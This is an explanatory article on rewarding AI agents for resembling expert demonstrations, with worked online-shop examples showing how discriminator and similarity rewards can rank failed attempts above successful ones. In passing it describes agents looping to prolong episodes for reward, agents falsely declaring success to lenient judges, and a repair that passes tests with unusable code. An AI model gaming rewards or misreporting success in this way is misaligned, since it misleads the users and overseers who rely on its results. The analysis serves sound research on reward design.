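# Rewarding AI agents for imitating demonstrators instead of completing the task

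## What does it mean to reward an agent for imitation instead of results?

An AI agent is a model that acts in several steps in an environment such as a website, a phone or a code repository. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the attempt succeeded, but for many tasks developers have no automatic way to check this. They can instead use an imitation reward, which is higher the more closely the agent's behaviour resembles recordings of experts. This lets them train agents on such tasks, but a failed attempt that resembles the experts' behaviour can score higher than a successful attempt that uses a different approach.

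### Agents, policies and rewards

Suppose an agent has to order two units of a product from an online shop. At each step it receives the current page and chooses an action, such as typing into a box or clicking a link. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. In a language-model agent, the model is the policy, since it generates each action as text. A trajectory is the full sequence of pages and actions in one attempt. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-using agents, also includes the agent's written reasoning in the trajectory.

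Reinforcement learning theory describes such a task by its states, its actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward for each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards counting for a little less. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that for language models every part of this description is already specified except the reward. The state is the text so far, an action is the next word or word fragment, and the transition appends the action to the text, but someone still has to supply the reward. A shop's website likewise responds to every click but gives no reward for following the buyer's instructions.

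*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward that developers supply as a proxy for what they want. Training optimizes the agent for this proxy. In GRPO, an algorithm common in language-model training, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes actions from above-average attempts more likely and actions from below-average attempts less likely.

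### Few checkers, many demonstrations

The ideal reward for the order comes from a task checker, a program that opens the shop's database afterwards and confirms an order for two units. Researchers can write one for a mock shop they built themselves, but they can't access a live retailer's database. Sun and colleagues note that existing test environments rely on a hand-written checker for each task, and that many tasks in real use have no checkable outcome. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *CUA-Gym* that hand-built task sets have trustworthy rewards but cover few applications, while sets that use a language model as judge cover many but verify results unreliably. To address this, they generate mock web applications, complete with checkers, in bulk.

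Decisive evidence, such as the contents of a saved file, may never appear on screen for a judging model to see, so *VeriCUA* (2026) trains judges that go back into the environment to check. Judges also accept agents' claims of success too readily. Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges against human verdicts and found that they far more often accepted a failed run in which the agent had declared success than rejected a good one. On the hardest cases, the best judge scored below 70%.

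Demonstrations, which are trajectories or answers produced by an expert (a person or a stronger model), are easier to get. For *OpenCUA* (2025), annotators recorded 22,625 desktop tasks on their own computers. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) turned internet videos of people using computers into more than 53,000 trajectories. For written answers, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point to highly upvoted replies on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, in *Escaping the Verifier*. Meta collected its employees' computer activity for AI training, but suspended the programme after protests and an internal leak, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

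Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *CUA-Suite* that continuous, high-quality video of experts at work is scarce, so they had people record about 10,000 tasks across 87 applications. Even so, recording a demonstration took much less time than obtaining a reliable verdict on a trajectory. The recordings total roughly 55 hours, or about 20 seconds per task, not counting the time spent labelling frames. Sun and colleagues spent around 800 human hours obtaining reliable verdicts on 1,019 trajectories, or about three quarters of an hour each.

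### From demonstrations to a reward

The simplest way to use demonstrations involves no reward. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further to give high probability to whatever the expert did at each recorded step. Robotics researchers call this behaviour cloning. The agent never acts for itself during this training, and it learns to act like the expert without learning how to judge which of two attempts of its own is better.

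Inverse reinforcement learning produces such a standard. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A developer first infers a reward under which the experts' conduct scores at least as well as any alternative, then trains a policy on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. This is attractive because a goal transfers to new settings better than a habit does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a reward for ending up with two units on order would still work in a shop with no search bar, where a recording of somebody typing into a search bar is of little use.

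In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng applied the idea to tasks such as driving, in which people balance several aims and would struggle to specify how much weight to give each. They assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

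Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour, so behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward. Imagine buyers who always use the search bar and always order the right quantity. Their conduct is equally optimal under a reward for the right quantity, a reward for using the search bar, any mixture of the two, or a reward of zero for everything. Ng and Russell proposed choosing rewards under which the observed behaviour outscores worse policies by the widest margin. But if those worse policies happen to browse by menu, a reward for using the search bar also produces a wide margin.

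Rewarding an agent for imitation has advantages over fine-tuning it on the same demonstrations. The agent gets to practise in situations its own actions created, including those that follow its mistakes, and is scored on what it does there. It can also work out its own reasoning. Most recorded answers don't include the thinking that led to them, and as Cai and colleagues explain, a great many lines of thought could precede any one answer, so there is no single one to teach through fine-tuning. A reward on the finished answer leaves the model free to find a line of thought that works.

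In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a small language model on 4,000 replies that a stronger model had written for either adults or children. A judging model preferred the replies of the model trained with supervised fine-tuning to the original model's in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Further training on a reward inferred from the same 4,000 replies raised this to 85.8%. Training on the inferred reward without fine-tuning first reached only 72.1%, so the reward worked better as a supplement to fine-tuning than as a replacement. With 500 demonstrations, the inferred reward alone did better than fine-tuning alone, at 64.6% against 57.9%, but the margins of error overlapped. The judge compared the quality of single replies, so these results do not establish that an agent would finish more multi-step tasks.

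### Two families of imitation reward

A discriminator reward comes from a second model, the discriminator, which learns to tell expert demonstrations from the agent's own attempts. Developers train it on labeled examples of both, and it outputs the probability that an attempt is an expert's. That probability, or its logarithm, becomes the agent's reward. As the agent improves, developers usually retrain the discriminator on the agent's newer attempts, a scheme that goes back to Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). The discriminator can be tiny. Wiliński and colleagues gave theirs eight features of a reply, including length, topic and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. It can also be a full language model that reasons before deciding. Cai and colleagues gave theirs an expert's answer and the agent's, and trained it to identify the expert's. *Learning to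 Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes a method of the same family, in which a judge learns from reference answers and then scores the model's completed responses. In the basic version of a discriminator reward, the training labels record who produced each attempt, not whether it succeeded.

Similarity rewards replace the learned judge with a rule that compares the agent's output with the expert's and returns a score, for instance one point whenever the agent picks the expert's action at a recorded step. For written answers, Cai and colleagues mention one method that rewards a model for matching a known reference answer and others that derive the reward from the probabilities the model assigns to the expert's answer. Wiliński and colleagues describe a looser comparison, in which a fixed language model converts texts into lists of numbers and training brings the statistics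 of the agent's texts closer to those of the experts'. Such rewards take little computation and are steady, since the rule does not change during training. Most of them need an expert's answer to the same task, whereas a discriminator in its simple form can score an attempt at a task that no expert recorded.

### Outcome and manner

The outcome of an attempt is what it achieved, judged by the goal of the task. The manner is how the agent went about it, which covers the route, the choice and order of actions, and in written work the wording and length. Annotators for Sun and colleagues made a similar distinction. They first decided whether a run had succeeded, then rated only the successful runs for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the intent.

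In the shop example, the buyer wants two units of a product, and the demonstrators, who are all competent, always find it through the search bar. In one attempt, the menu run, the agent clicks through the product categories, finds the item, sets the quantity to two and pays. In another, the search run, it types the product's name into the search bar as the demonstrators do, opens the right page, sets the quantity to three and pays. The search run is more like the demonstrations, but only the menu run completes the task.

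A task checker would give the menu run a reward of 1 and the search run 0. An imitation reward may well wrongly rank the search run higher, because it differs from the demonstrations by a single digit, while the menu run differs in many actions. If the imitation rewards were, for example, 0.8 for the search run and 0.4 for the menu run, the average would be 0.6. GRPO would then make the search run's actions more likely, including the order for three, and the menu run's actions less likely, including the order for two.

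A run that searched and ordered two would score higher than both. An imitation reward can therefore give the best run the highest score and still rank the others in the wrong order. Scoring the best run correctly helps little during training, when most of an agent's runs fall short of it.

Wrong ranking is a different problem from poor copying, which is older and better understood. An agent trained only on recorded steps can make a mistake, land on a page that no recording contains, and then make more mistakes. Sun and van der Schaar give the standard result that if the agent errs at a rate ε on pages the experts visited, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow with T²ε. For a 20-step order and a 1% error rate, that is 4 mistakes. If an expert can label the pages the agent itself reaches, the number grows only with Tε, or 0.2 here. Both bounds also include a constant. An agent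 that goes off course this way looks less and less like the demonstrators, so it would correctly receive a lower imitation reward, and more demonstrations or practice should help it. In the shop example, the agent scores high even though the order is wrong, because the reward itself is faulty.

Sometimes the manner is also part of what the user wants. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a program repair that passes every test by replacing a whole function with unrecognisable code, which is of little use to a programmer who has to maintain it. Explaining something to a child takes a different manner from explaining it to an adult, and getting the manner right is most of the task. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, lists purchasing among the tasks that require correct procedure and attention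 to the user's preferences as well as a completed form. Even a plain verdict of success can depend on manner. Sun and colleagues failed any run whose answer the agent had not obtained or verified through the environment, even if the answer was correct.

The menu run would be wrong if the buyer's employer allowed purchases only through the search bar, perhaps because the menus also list unapproved suppliers. In that case, the reward should mark the run down for browsing. Recordings of the demonstrators would look the same with or without this rule. Ordinarily, the buyer has no such rule and wants two units by whatever route the agent finds.

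## Why does a discriminator reward resemblance?

A discriminator is trained on labels that record only who produced each attempt, so its output measures how typical an attempt is of the experts compared with the agent. Success affects the reward only to the extent that the experts and the agent succeed at different rates. Most methods of this kind are based on Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). We can work out when GAIL's reward ranks attempts wrongly with simple arithmetic.

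### The training loop

GAIL starts from a fixed set of demonstrations and an untrained policy. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the loop, which repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task with its current policy, and the program records each state and the action the agent took there.
2. The program mixes these state-action pairs with the experts', labels the experts' pairs 1 and the agent's pairs 0, and trains the discriminator to predict the label. Its output, D, is the estimated probability that a pair came from an expert.
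3. The discriminator now stays fixed while a reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy. Each pair earns a reward of −ln(1 − D), which rises with D, so the policy earns most for actions that the discriminator mistakes for an expert's.
4. The agent makes new attempts with the improved policy, and the loop returns to the second step.

Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels, with D high for the agent, but most current software follows the convention above. In Santana's illustration, a policy update raises the score of the agent's attempts from 0.3 to 0.7, and retraining the discriminator lowers it to 0.5. The same behaviour can therefore receive a lower reward after each round, which keeps pushing the policy towards the experts' behaviour.

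The method needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that 200 recorded steps from four demonstrations can be enough on standard simulated control tasks, but the agent may need 25 million steps of its own.

### What the reward measures

Consider one state-action pair. Suppose it makes up a fraction p_expert of the experts' data and a fraction p_agent of the agent's, and that training uses equal amounts of both. The discriminator's loss is −ln D on an expert example and −ln(1 − D) on an agent example, so this pair contributes

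−p_expert ln D − p_agent ln(1 − D).

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to D is zero, which happens when p_expert / D = p_agent / (1 − D). Solving for D gives the optimal discriminator, a standard result that also appears in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022):

D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_agent).

Dividing D by 1 − D leaves p_expert / p_agent, and taking logarithms gives

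ln D − ln(1 − D) = ln(p_expert / p_agent).

This log-ratio can serve directly as the reward, as *DiffAIL* (2023) points out. It is positive for whatever experts do more often than the agent, negative for whatever they do less often, and zero where the two frequencies are equal. It depends only on those frequencies and has no term for the task's goal.

Other versions of the reward are functions of the same ratio. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. GAIL's −ln(1 − D) equals ln(1 + e^ℓ), where ℓ is the log-ratio, and is always positive. A common variant, ln D, equals −ln(1 + e^−ℓ) and is always negative. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a later method, uses ℓ itself. All three rewards rise with ℓ, so they rank any two single steps in the same order.

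The derivation assumes equal amounts of expert and agent data. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) gives the general case, in which unequal amounts add the same constant to the log-ratio everywhere. This constant doesn't change how single steps rank, but it can change how attempts of different lengths rank, because it is added more times in a longer attempt.

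### Success and the search bar

The same derivation holds if the discriminator scores whole runs. Suppose that in the online shop the experts order correctly in 95% of runs and use the search bar in 95%. The agent also orders correctly in 95% of runs but uses the search bar in only 20%, and otherwise browses by menu. Suppose too that the discriminator sees only these two features, and that they are independent for experts and agent alike. There are then four kinds of run:

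| Run | Share of experts' runs | Share of agent's runs | D | Reward, ln(p_expert / p_agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, correct order | 90.25% | 19% | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| Search, wrong order | 4.75% | 1% | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| Menu, correct order | 4.75% | 76% | 0.06 | −2.77 |
| Menu, wrong order | 0.25% | 4% | 0.06 | −2.77 |

Because the features are independent, the reward is the sum of two parts. A correct order earns ln(0.95/0.95) = 0, and a wrong order earns ln(0.05/0.05) = 0. Searching earns ln(0.95/0.20) = 1.56, and not searching earns ln(0.05/0.80) = −2.77. A failed run that used the search bar therefore outscores a successful run that did not by 4.33. The discriminator in this example is perfect and has unlimited data, but it gives no reward for success because the agent and the experts succeed equally often, so success does not help tell them apart.

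If the agent starts to order carelessly as training continues, wrong orders become evidence that a run came from the agent, and the retrained discriminator penalises them. Suppose the agent's success rate drops to 50% while it still searches in 20% of runs. A correct order now earns 0.64 and a wrong one −2.30. But the failed search run still scores higher (−0.74) than the successful menu run (−2.13).

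Because the experts in this example succeed and search equally often, the reward gives more weight to whichever the agent does less often. If the agent searches 20% of the time, a successful menu run outscores a failed search run only when the agent's success rate is below 20%. If the agent searches more often, the successful run can rank higher, as it should, without such a low success rate. At 60% searching and 50% success, the successful menu run scores −1.44 and the failed search run −1.84.

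### When matching the experts is enough

The worry about misranked runs has a good answer if this process runs to its end, because a policy that matched the experts in everything would also match their success rate. Ho and Ermon make this precise using the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. The expected total of any reward defined on states and actions depends only on this measure. An agent whose measure equals the experts' therefore does as well as they do on the true reward, even though nobody wrote that reward down. An ideal discriminator then outputs one half everywhere, so no kind of run earns more than any other.

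Ho and Ermon's experiments support this under favourable conditions. They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run, using as experts policies they had trained on the true reward. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the experts' performance, and on the humanoid it equalled them at every number of demonstrations tried. The experts controlled the same simulated bodies as the agent, so the agent could reproduce almost all of their behaviour.

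Human demonstrators are harder to match than artificial ones. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) reports on more than 500,000 trained agents across ten control tasks. It concludes that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, and that methods tested only on artificial demonstrations may perform poorly on human ones.

The reply fails if the agent cannot copy the experts' manner without losing accuracy. Suppose the agent orders correctly in 95% of its menu runs but only 50% of its search runs, perhaps because it misreads the results page, while the experts are right 95% of the time with either method. With an ideal discriminator, retrained after every change in the policy, the average log-ratio reward is highest when the agent searches in 89% of its runs, which gives it a success rate of only 55%. Always using the menus would raise the success rate to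 95% but lower the average reward from −0.77 to −3.00. The wrong ranking persists at the end of training because the agent cannot fully imitate the experts, and the reward is highest for the closest imitation it can achieve.

Some differences between the agent's runs and the experts' have nothing to do with the route. For example, a person's pointer drifts across the screen before a click, whereas an agent's may jump straight to the target. If the agent can never remove such a difference, an ideal log-ratio reward falls by the same amount for all its runs, so their ranking doesn't change. But GAIL's own reward, −ln(1 − D), flattens out near zero. If the difference makes every one of the agent's runs a thousand times less typical of experts, this reward falls to about 0.005 for a search run and 0.00006 for a menu run. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes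 this as a general hazard, since a discriminator that perfectly separates agent runs from expert runs gives the agent a nearly constant reward. A real discriminator may also fail to learn the useful features, because one easy feature already brings its loss close to zero.

A discriminator that can barely separate agent from expert, with outputs near one half, does not prove success either, because it may be missing differences between them. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a table game with pegs and a ball, trained GAIL stably, with a discriminator accuracy of 55–60%, close to guessing, but the agent still played poorly. The discriminator had picked up one relevant feature, the distance between peg and ball, but may have separated expert from agent on the size of their actions alone. It also judged single frames, so it could not detect differences that appear only across a sequence.

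A small set of demonstrations also causes problems. Ho and Ermon note that in a large environment, a finite sample contains almost none of the possible state-action pairs, so exact matching would keep the agent out of some states merely because no demonstration included them. Their method relies on a neural network to generalise between similar pairs. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) argues that adversarial methods often force the agent to follow the teacher's trajectory even where it does not suit the current state, and that using fewer demonstrations makes this worse.

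### Robots, coloured blocks and irrelevant features

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, or TRAIL (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019), reports the best-known experiments on this failure. It divides the features a discriminator can use into task-relevant ones, which indicate performance, and spurious ones, which happen to differ between expert and agent recordings. Early in training, the discriminator can use either kind to tell the recordings apart. As the agent improves, its task-relevant features come to resemble the experts', as in the 95%-against-95% case from the shop, so the discriminator must rely more on the spurious ones. The reward then becomes uninformative and the agent's performance declines.

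The experiments testing this argument used simulated robot arms that had to lift, stack or insert objects, with 100 human demonstrations for each task. The discriminator received camera images. Each attempt lasted 200 steps and scored one point for each step at which the task was complete, but the imitation agents never received this score.

The first of the remedy's two parts is early stopping, which limits how many of the agent's successes enter the training data. Those successes make it harder for the discriminator to use success to tell the agent's attempts from the demonstrations. The program therefore restarts an attempt once the discriminator's score has stayed above its median for that attempt for ten steps in a row. The goal state then remains much more common in the demonstrations than in the agent's data, so the discriminator continues to reward it.

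The second part trains the discriminator to ignore differences irrelevant to the task. The researchers took the first ten frames of expert and agent attempts, before either had done much of the task. Any difference between the two sets, such as lighting or an object's starting position, must be spurious. Whenever the discriminator classified these frames with at least 50% accuracy, the training objective reversed its sign on them, which pushed the discriminator to stop using whatever it had relied on. Frames from a robot moving at random worked about equally well.

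On four tasks with no deliberately added distractions, plain GAIL failed and TRAIL reached the level of the human demonstrators. Behaviour cloning partly solved one of the four. An agent trained on the true score, with the demonstrations added to its experience, also solved only one, because it rarely earned a point. The discriminator's reward gives feedback at every step, which helped more on these tasks than an accurate but very infrequent reward.

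The clearest test added two irrelevant blocks to the lifting task. GAIL with early stopping scored about 165 out of 200 without the extra blocks and about 30 with them, while full TRAIL scored about 155 without them and 180 with them. Żołna and colleagues traced GAIL's collapse to the discriminator, which had memorised the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations and could identify the agent from any other arrangement. In a further experiment, they started the agent's training attempts from arrangements copied from the demonstrations, so the memorised positions no longer helped the discriminator, and GAIL with early stopping did much better.

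The researchers also recorded 25 demonstrations that were not used in training. The discriminator from GAIL with early stopping scored its training demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below 0.5, so it classified new human successes as the agent's work. TRAIL's discriminator scored both sets alike. For comparison, the researchers tried a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame, as a discriminator would give if it could separate the two perfectly using an irrelevant detail. Agents trained on this reward scored about half as much as TRAIL's on plain lifting and less than 5 points with the extra blocks.

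The remedy wasn't enough on its own, and all the main results also used data augmentation (random changes to the brightness, cropping and rotation of the images). Without augmentation, TRAIL's score on lifting with extra blocks fell from about 180 to about 10. Choosing the comparison frames also requires judging what is irrelevant. In the shop, frames from the start of each run would show differences in browser or screen size, and the discriminator could unlearn those. Use of the search bar comes later, as part of the task, so this version of the method would not remove the preference for searching.

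The experiments show that a discriminator can fail to reward success. They provide less evidence about whether it will reward a failed attempt that imitates the experts' style, because the agent can't copy the starting positions of spare blocks as it could copy a style.

### Treating the agent's attempts as unlabelled

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) attributes the problem to the labels. GAIL labels everything the agent does as a negative example. This is reasonable while the agent behaves randomly, but a competent agent produces successes, and the discriminator is then trained to distinguish them from the experts' successes. The paper proposes treating demonstrations as examples of success and the agent's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of success and failure.

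The method estimates a discriminator's loss on the failures without knowing which attempts failed. It computes the loss from labeling all the agent's data as failures, then subtracts η times the loss from labeling the demonstrations as failures, where η is the assumed share of successes in the agent's data. If the agent's successes look like the demonstrations, the remainder is the loss due to real failures. A lower limit on this remainder keeps a flexible neural network from driving it far below zero, which would be another form of overfitting.

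Xu and Denil then checked for overfitting on a task in which a simulated arm lifts a banana-shaped object. During training they tracked how often each discriminator classified four sets of data as successes: the training demonstrations, demonstrations held out of training, held-out failures and the agent's own attempts. GAIL's discriminator continued to accept the training demonstrations, but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. The new discriminator accepted all the demonstrations in both sets, and accepted more of the agent's attempts as the agent improved. Both discriminators rejected nearly all the held-out failures.

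The last result matters for ranking because GAIL's discriminator misjudged unfamiliar successes but not the failures in this test. An agent trained against it would have gone unrewarded for those successes, but the test gives no sign that it would have earned much reward for failing.

With the new discriminator, the agent came close to expert performance on lifting. On a harder stacking task, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but did not reach the best possible result. Both results depended on η. The discriminator classified everything as a failure when η was too low and as a success when η was too high. Xu and Denil found by trial that 0.5 worked best for lifting and kept it fixed, although the true share of successes rises as the agent learns.

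Changing the labels does not remove the preference for the experts' route, because the method assumes that the agent's successes are distributed like the demonstrations. Under this objective, the discriminator's ideal output is η × p_expert / p_agent, capped at 1. With the original shop figures and η at 0.5, every search run scores 1 and every menu run scores about 0.03, whether or not the order was right. Menu runs are rare among the demonstrations, so the discriminator treats nearly all of them as failures.

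### Rewards that favour long or short attempts

GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), can also go wrong because it is positive at every step and reinforcement learning maximises the total over an attempt. Kostrikov and colleagues found that this gives an agent an incentive to prolong an attempt, since it receives no more reward after finishing. An agent may move in loops or make tiny movements near states that the experts visited, and so keep earning reward without finishing the task.

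They illustrate this with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator comparing the two gives D = 1/2 for moving from 1 to 2, 2/3 for moving from 2 to the goal and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. Using natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the expert's route totals 1.78 and the longer route 2.44. The step back earns no reward, but it lets the agent collect the reward for the first move twice.

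An agent can learn a good deal from the sign of the reward alone. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for everything, so that it contained no information about the experts, and trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop without falling. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behaviour cloning, because staying upright extended the attempt and so earned more reward. A good result on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the goal.

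The same bias is harmful where speed matters. On tasks in which a simulated arm had to reach a block quickly or push one block against another, the always-positive reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. An always-negative reward such as ln D instead encourages the agent to end an attempt early. The plain log-ratio can do this too, especially early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the demonstrators and most steps receive a negative reward. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is probably why both rewards did poorly on a set of small arcade games.

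Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by extending the comparison beyond the end of the attempt. Ordinary GAIL implicitly gives zero reward after an attempt ends. Their version adds an artificial "finished" state to expert and agent recordings, and the discriminator learns a reward for it. With this change, the agent quickly learned the arm tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations. The bias arises only when an agent collects reward step by step, so a discriminator that scores a completed response once, as in adversarial training of language models on reference answers, avoids it. However, the learned reward for finishing still depends on comparison with the experts. If an agent found a quicker route, an ideal discriminator would give it a lower reward because it would spend more time in the finished state than they did.

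## How does matching the expert's actions penalise other correct routes?

Similarity rewards, which score the agent's action by a fixed comparison with the expert's, can also rank attempts wrongly. At many points in a task, several actions would work, but a recording contains only the one the expert chose. An agent that takes another correct action therefore often scores no better than one that makes a mistake, and sometimes scores worse.

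### Points for the expert's action

Developers often train screen-operating agents with rewards of this kind because the training needs only recordings. The program gives the agent a recorded screenshot, the user's instruction and the list of actions so far. The agent proposes several next actions, a rule scores each one against the expert's, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring proposals more likely. The program never runs the proposals in an app, so it has no information about what would have happened next.

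*UI-R1* (Lu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives one point for choosing the expert's type of action, such as a click or a scroll, one point if a click lands inside the box around the element the expert clicked, and one point for answering in the required format. *GUI-R1* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar points and adds one for typed text. The text earns this point if its F1 score against the expert's text, a measure of overlap between the two, is above 0.5. If the rule counts shared words, "red ceramic mug" has an F1 of 0.67 against "blue ceramic mug" and earns the full point.

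Suppose the quantity box in the online shop shows 1 and the expert types 2 into it. Under the GUI-R1 rule, an agent that types 3 earns the point for action type but not the point for text. An agent that clicks the plus button beside the box also changes the quantity to 2, but earns neither point. The UI-R1 answer format has no field for typed text, so typing 3 would earn as much as typing 2.

Lu and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by using instructions that each name a single step, such as "Click the menu icon in the top left corner". Only one element fits that description, so checking for a match with the expert is close to checking whether the agent did the step correctly. Half of the 3,000 training examples in GUI-R1 instead give only the overall goal, as the shop's buyer does, and leave the agent to choose a route.

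Later systems changed the details of the rule. *HiconAgent* (2025) scores a click by its distance from the expert's click, so closer clicks earn more. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) uses a language model to check typed text, which allows different wording. Both still require the expert's type of action, so an agent that clicks the plus button where the expert typed still loses those points. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes rule-based rewards as approximations for particular tasks and warns against treating them as complete ground truth.

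Training with these rewards makes agents match experts more often. Lu and colleagues report that training on only 136 tasks raised a small model's accuracy by 12.7% on AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks. Luo and colleagues report that a model of similar size improved from 55.65% to 80.88% on average across four sets of single-step instructions. Both figures measure step accuracy, the share of recorded steps at which the agent picks the expert's action. Step accuracy uses much the same rule as the reward, so an increase doesn't establish that the agent completes more tasks.

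### Partial credit for similar text

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser comparison to solve a different problem, which arises when an agent fails every attempt at a hard task. A task checker gives all the attempts the same score, so GRPO has no better attempt to learn from. A reward for partial resemblance to the expert still gives the attempts different scores.

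Their method first cuts each expert solution into steps. Each training exercise contains the problem and the expert's first few steps, and the model has to produce the next one. The model writes out its reasoning and then commits to an action, which might be a line of algebra or a command in a code repository. Only the action counts towards the reward. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. Otherwise the reward is

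R = 2M / T,

where T is the total length of the two actions and M is the number of characters that match. To find M, a standard Python function looks for the longest run of characters that both strings share, then searches for further matches to the left and right of it. Identical strings score 1 and strings with nothing in common score 0.

Suppose the expert's next action in the shop is `set_quantity(2)` and the agent writes `set_quantity(3)`. Each string has 15 characters, so T = 30. All but the digit match, so M = 14 and the reward is 28/30, or 0.93, although the quantity is wrong. If the agent instead writes `click(plus)`, the quantity is right, but only three characters match and T = 26, so the reward is 0.23. It is 0.15 if the program passes the two strings to the function in the opposite order. One wrong character in an action of L characters lowers the reward by only 1/L, so the penalty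 for a single error is even smaller in a long command.

Suppose the agent samples `set_quantity(2)` once, `set_quantity(3)` once and `click(plus)` twice. GRPO subtracts the average of their scores, 0.60, from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The expert's action, `set_quantity(2)`, then gets 1.09, the wrong quantity, `set_quantity(3)`, gets 0.91, and each `click(plus)`, a correct alternative, gets −1.00. Training therefore reinforces ordering three almost as strongly as the expert's action, and makes the correct alternative less likely.

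The same thing can happen in mathematics. If the expert writes "x = 2", the equivalent "2 = x" scores 0.6 and the false "x = 3" scores 0.8.

Even so, the method improved performance on actual tasks. For mathematics, Deng and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard questions with solutions by the language model DeepSeek R1. They tested it on four sets of competition-level problems, where the score depends on the final answer, not on similarity to a demonstrator.

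| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's written solutions | 16.3 |
| Reward for correct final answers | 24.5 |
| Similarity reward on whole solutions | 25.9 |
| Similarity reward on single steps | 27.6 |
| Similarity reward on single steps, then reward for correct answers | 28.3 |

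The gain from the step-level reward is modest and may be smaller than reported, since the individual scores the paper lists for that row average 26.9, not 27.6. The advantage over fine-tuning is much clearer, because fine-tuning on these few, difficult solutions made the model considerably worse, while rewarding similarity to them did not. Part of the benefit came from discarding exercises on which all the model's answers scored about the same. Without that filter, the average was 24.7, no better than the original model's.

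For software engineering, the researchers took 5,000 trajectories in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had repaired code, all verified as correct, and split them by step into 134,000 exercises. They tested the trained model on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real programming issues. When told which files to edit, it resolved 14.8% of the issues, against 5.8% for the original model and 8.4% for SWE-Gym-7B, a model fine-tuned from the same starting point. When it also had to find the files, it resolved 8.6%, against 3.2% for the original model and 4.2% for SWE-Gym-7B. The comparison with SWE-Gym-7B doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because that model dates from 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed, and was therefore trained on different data.

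Misranked alternatives probably do little harm in these experiments. A model that solves 3% of issues has few working routes to lose, and copying an expert whose repairs all work is likely to help it. Every exercise also begins from the expert's partial solution, where the expert's next step is more often the natural one. An agent that can already buy the product through the menus has more to lose. Deng and colleagues add that the method needs expert work that divides cleanly into steps and a model competent enough for its attempts to receive varied scores. They leave the effect of other similarity functions to future research.

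### Partial verifiability

In *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), each screen has a set of valid actions, those that correctly advance the task, and the recording contains one of them. *GUI-Libra* calls a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other "partially verifiable". A match shows that the action is valid, but a mismatch doesn't show that it is invalid, because other actions may also be valid. In the shop, typing 3 and pressing the plus button both score 0, and the recording doesn't show that one of them was right.

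Rewards in practice don't meet even the first half of this definition. A match shows that an action is valid only if the expert's recorded action was valid, and Yang and colleagues found errors in about 20% of AndroidControl's action types and click positions. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) likewise lists incorrect expert actions among the benchmark's flaws, along with steps that have several valid actions. GUI-Libra's rule for typed text also accepts any F1 above 0.5, so the red mug would count as a match for the blue one.

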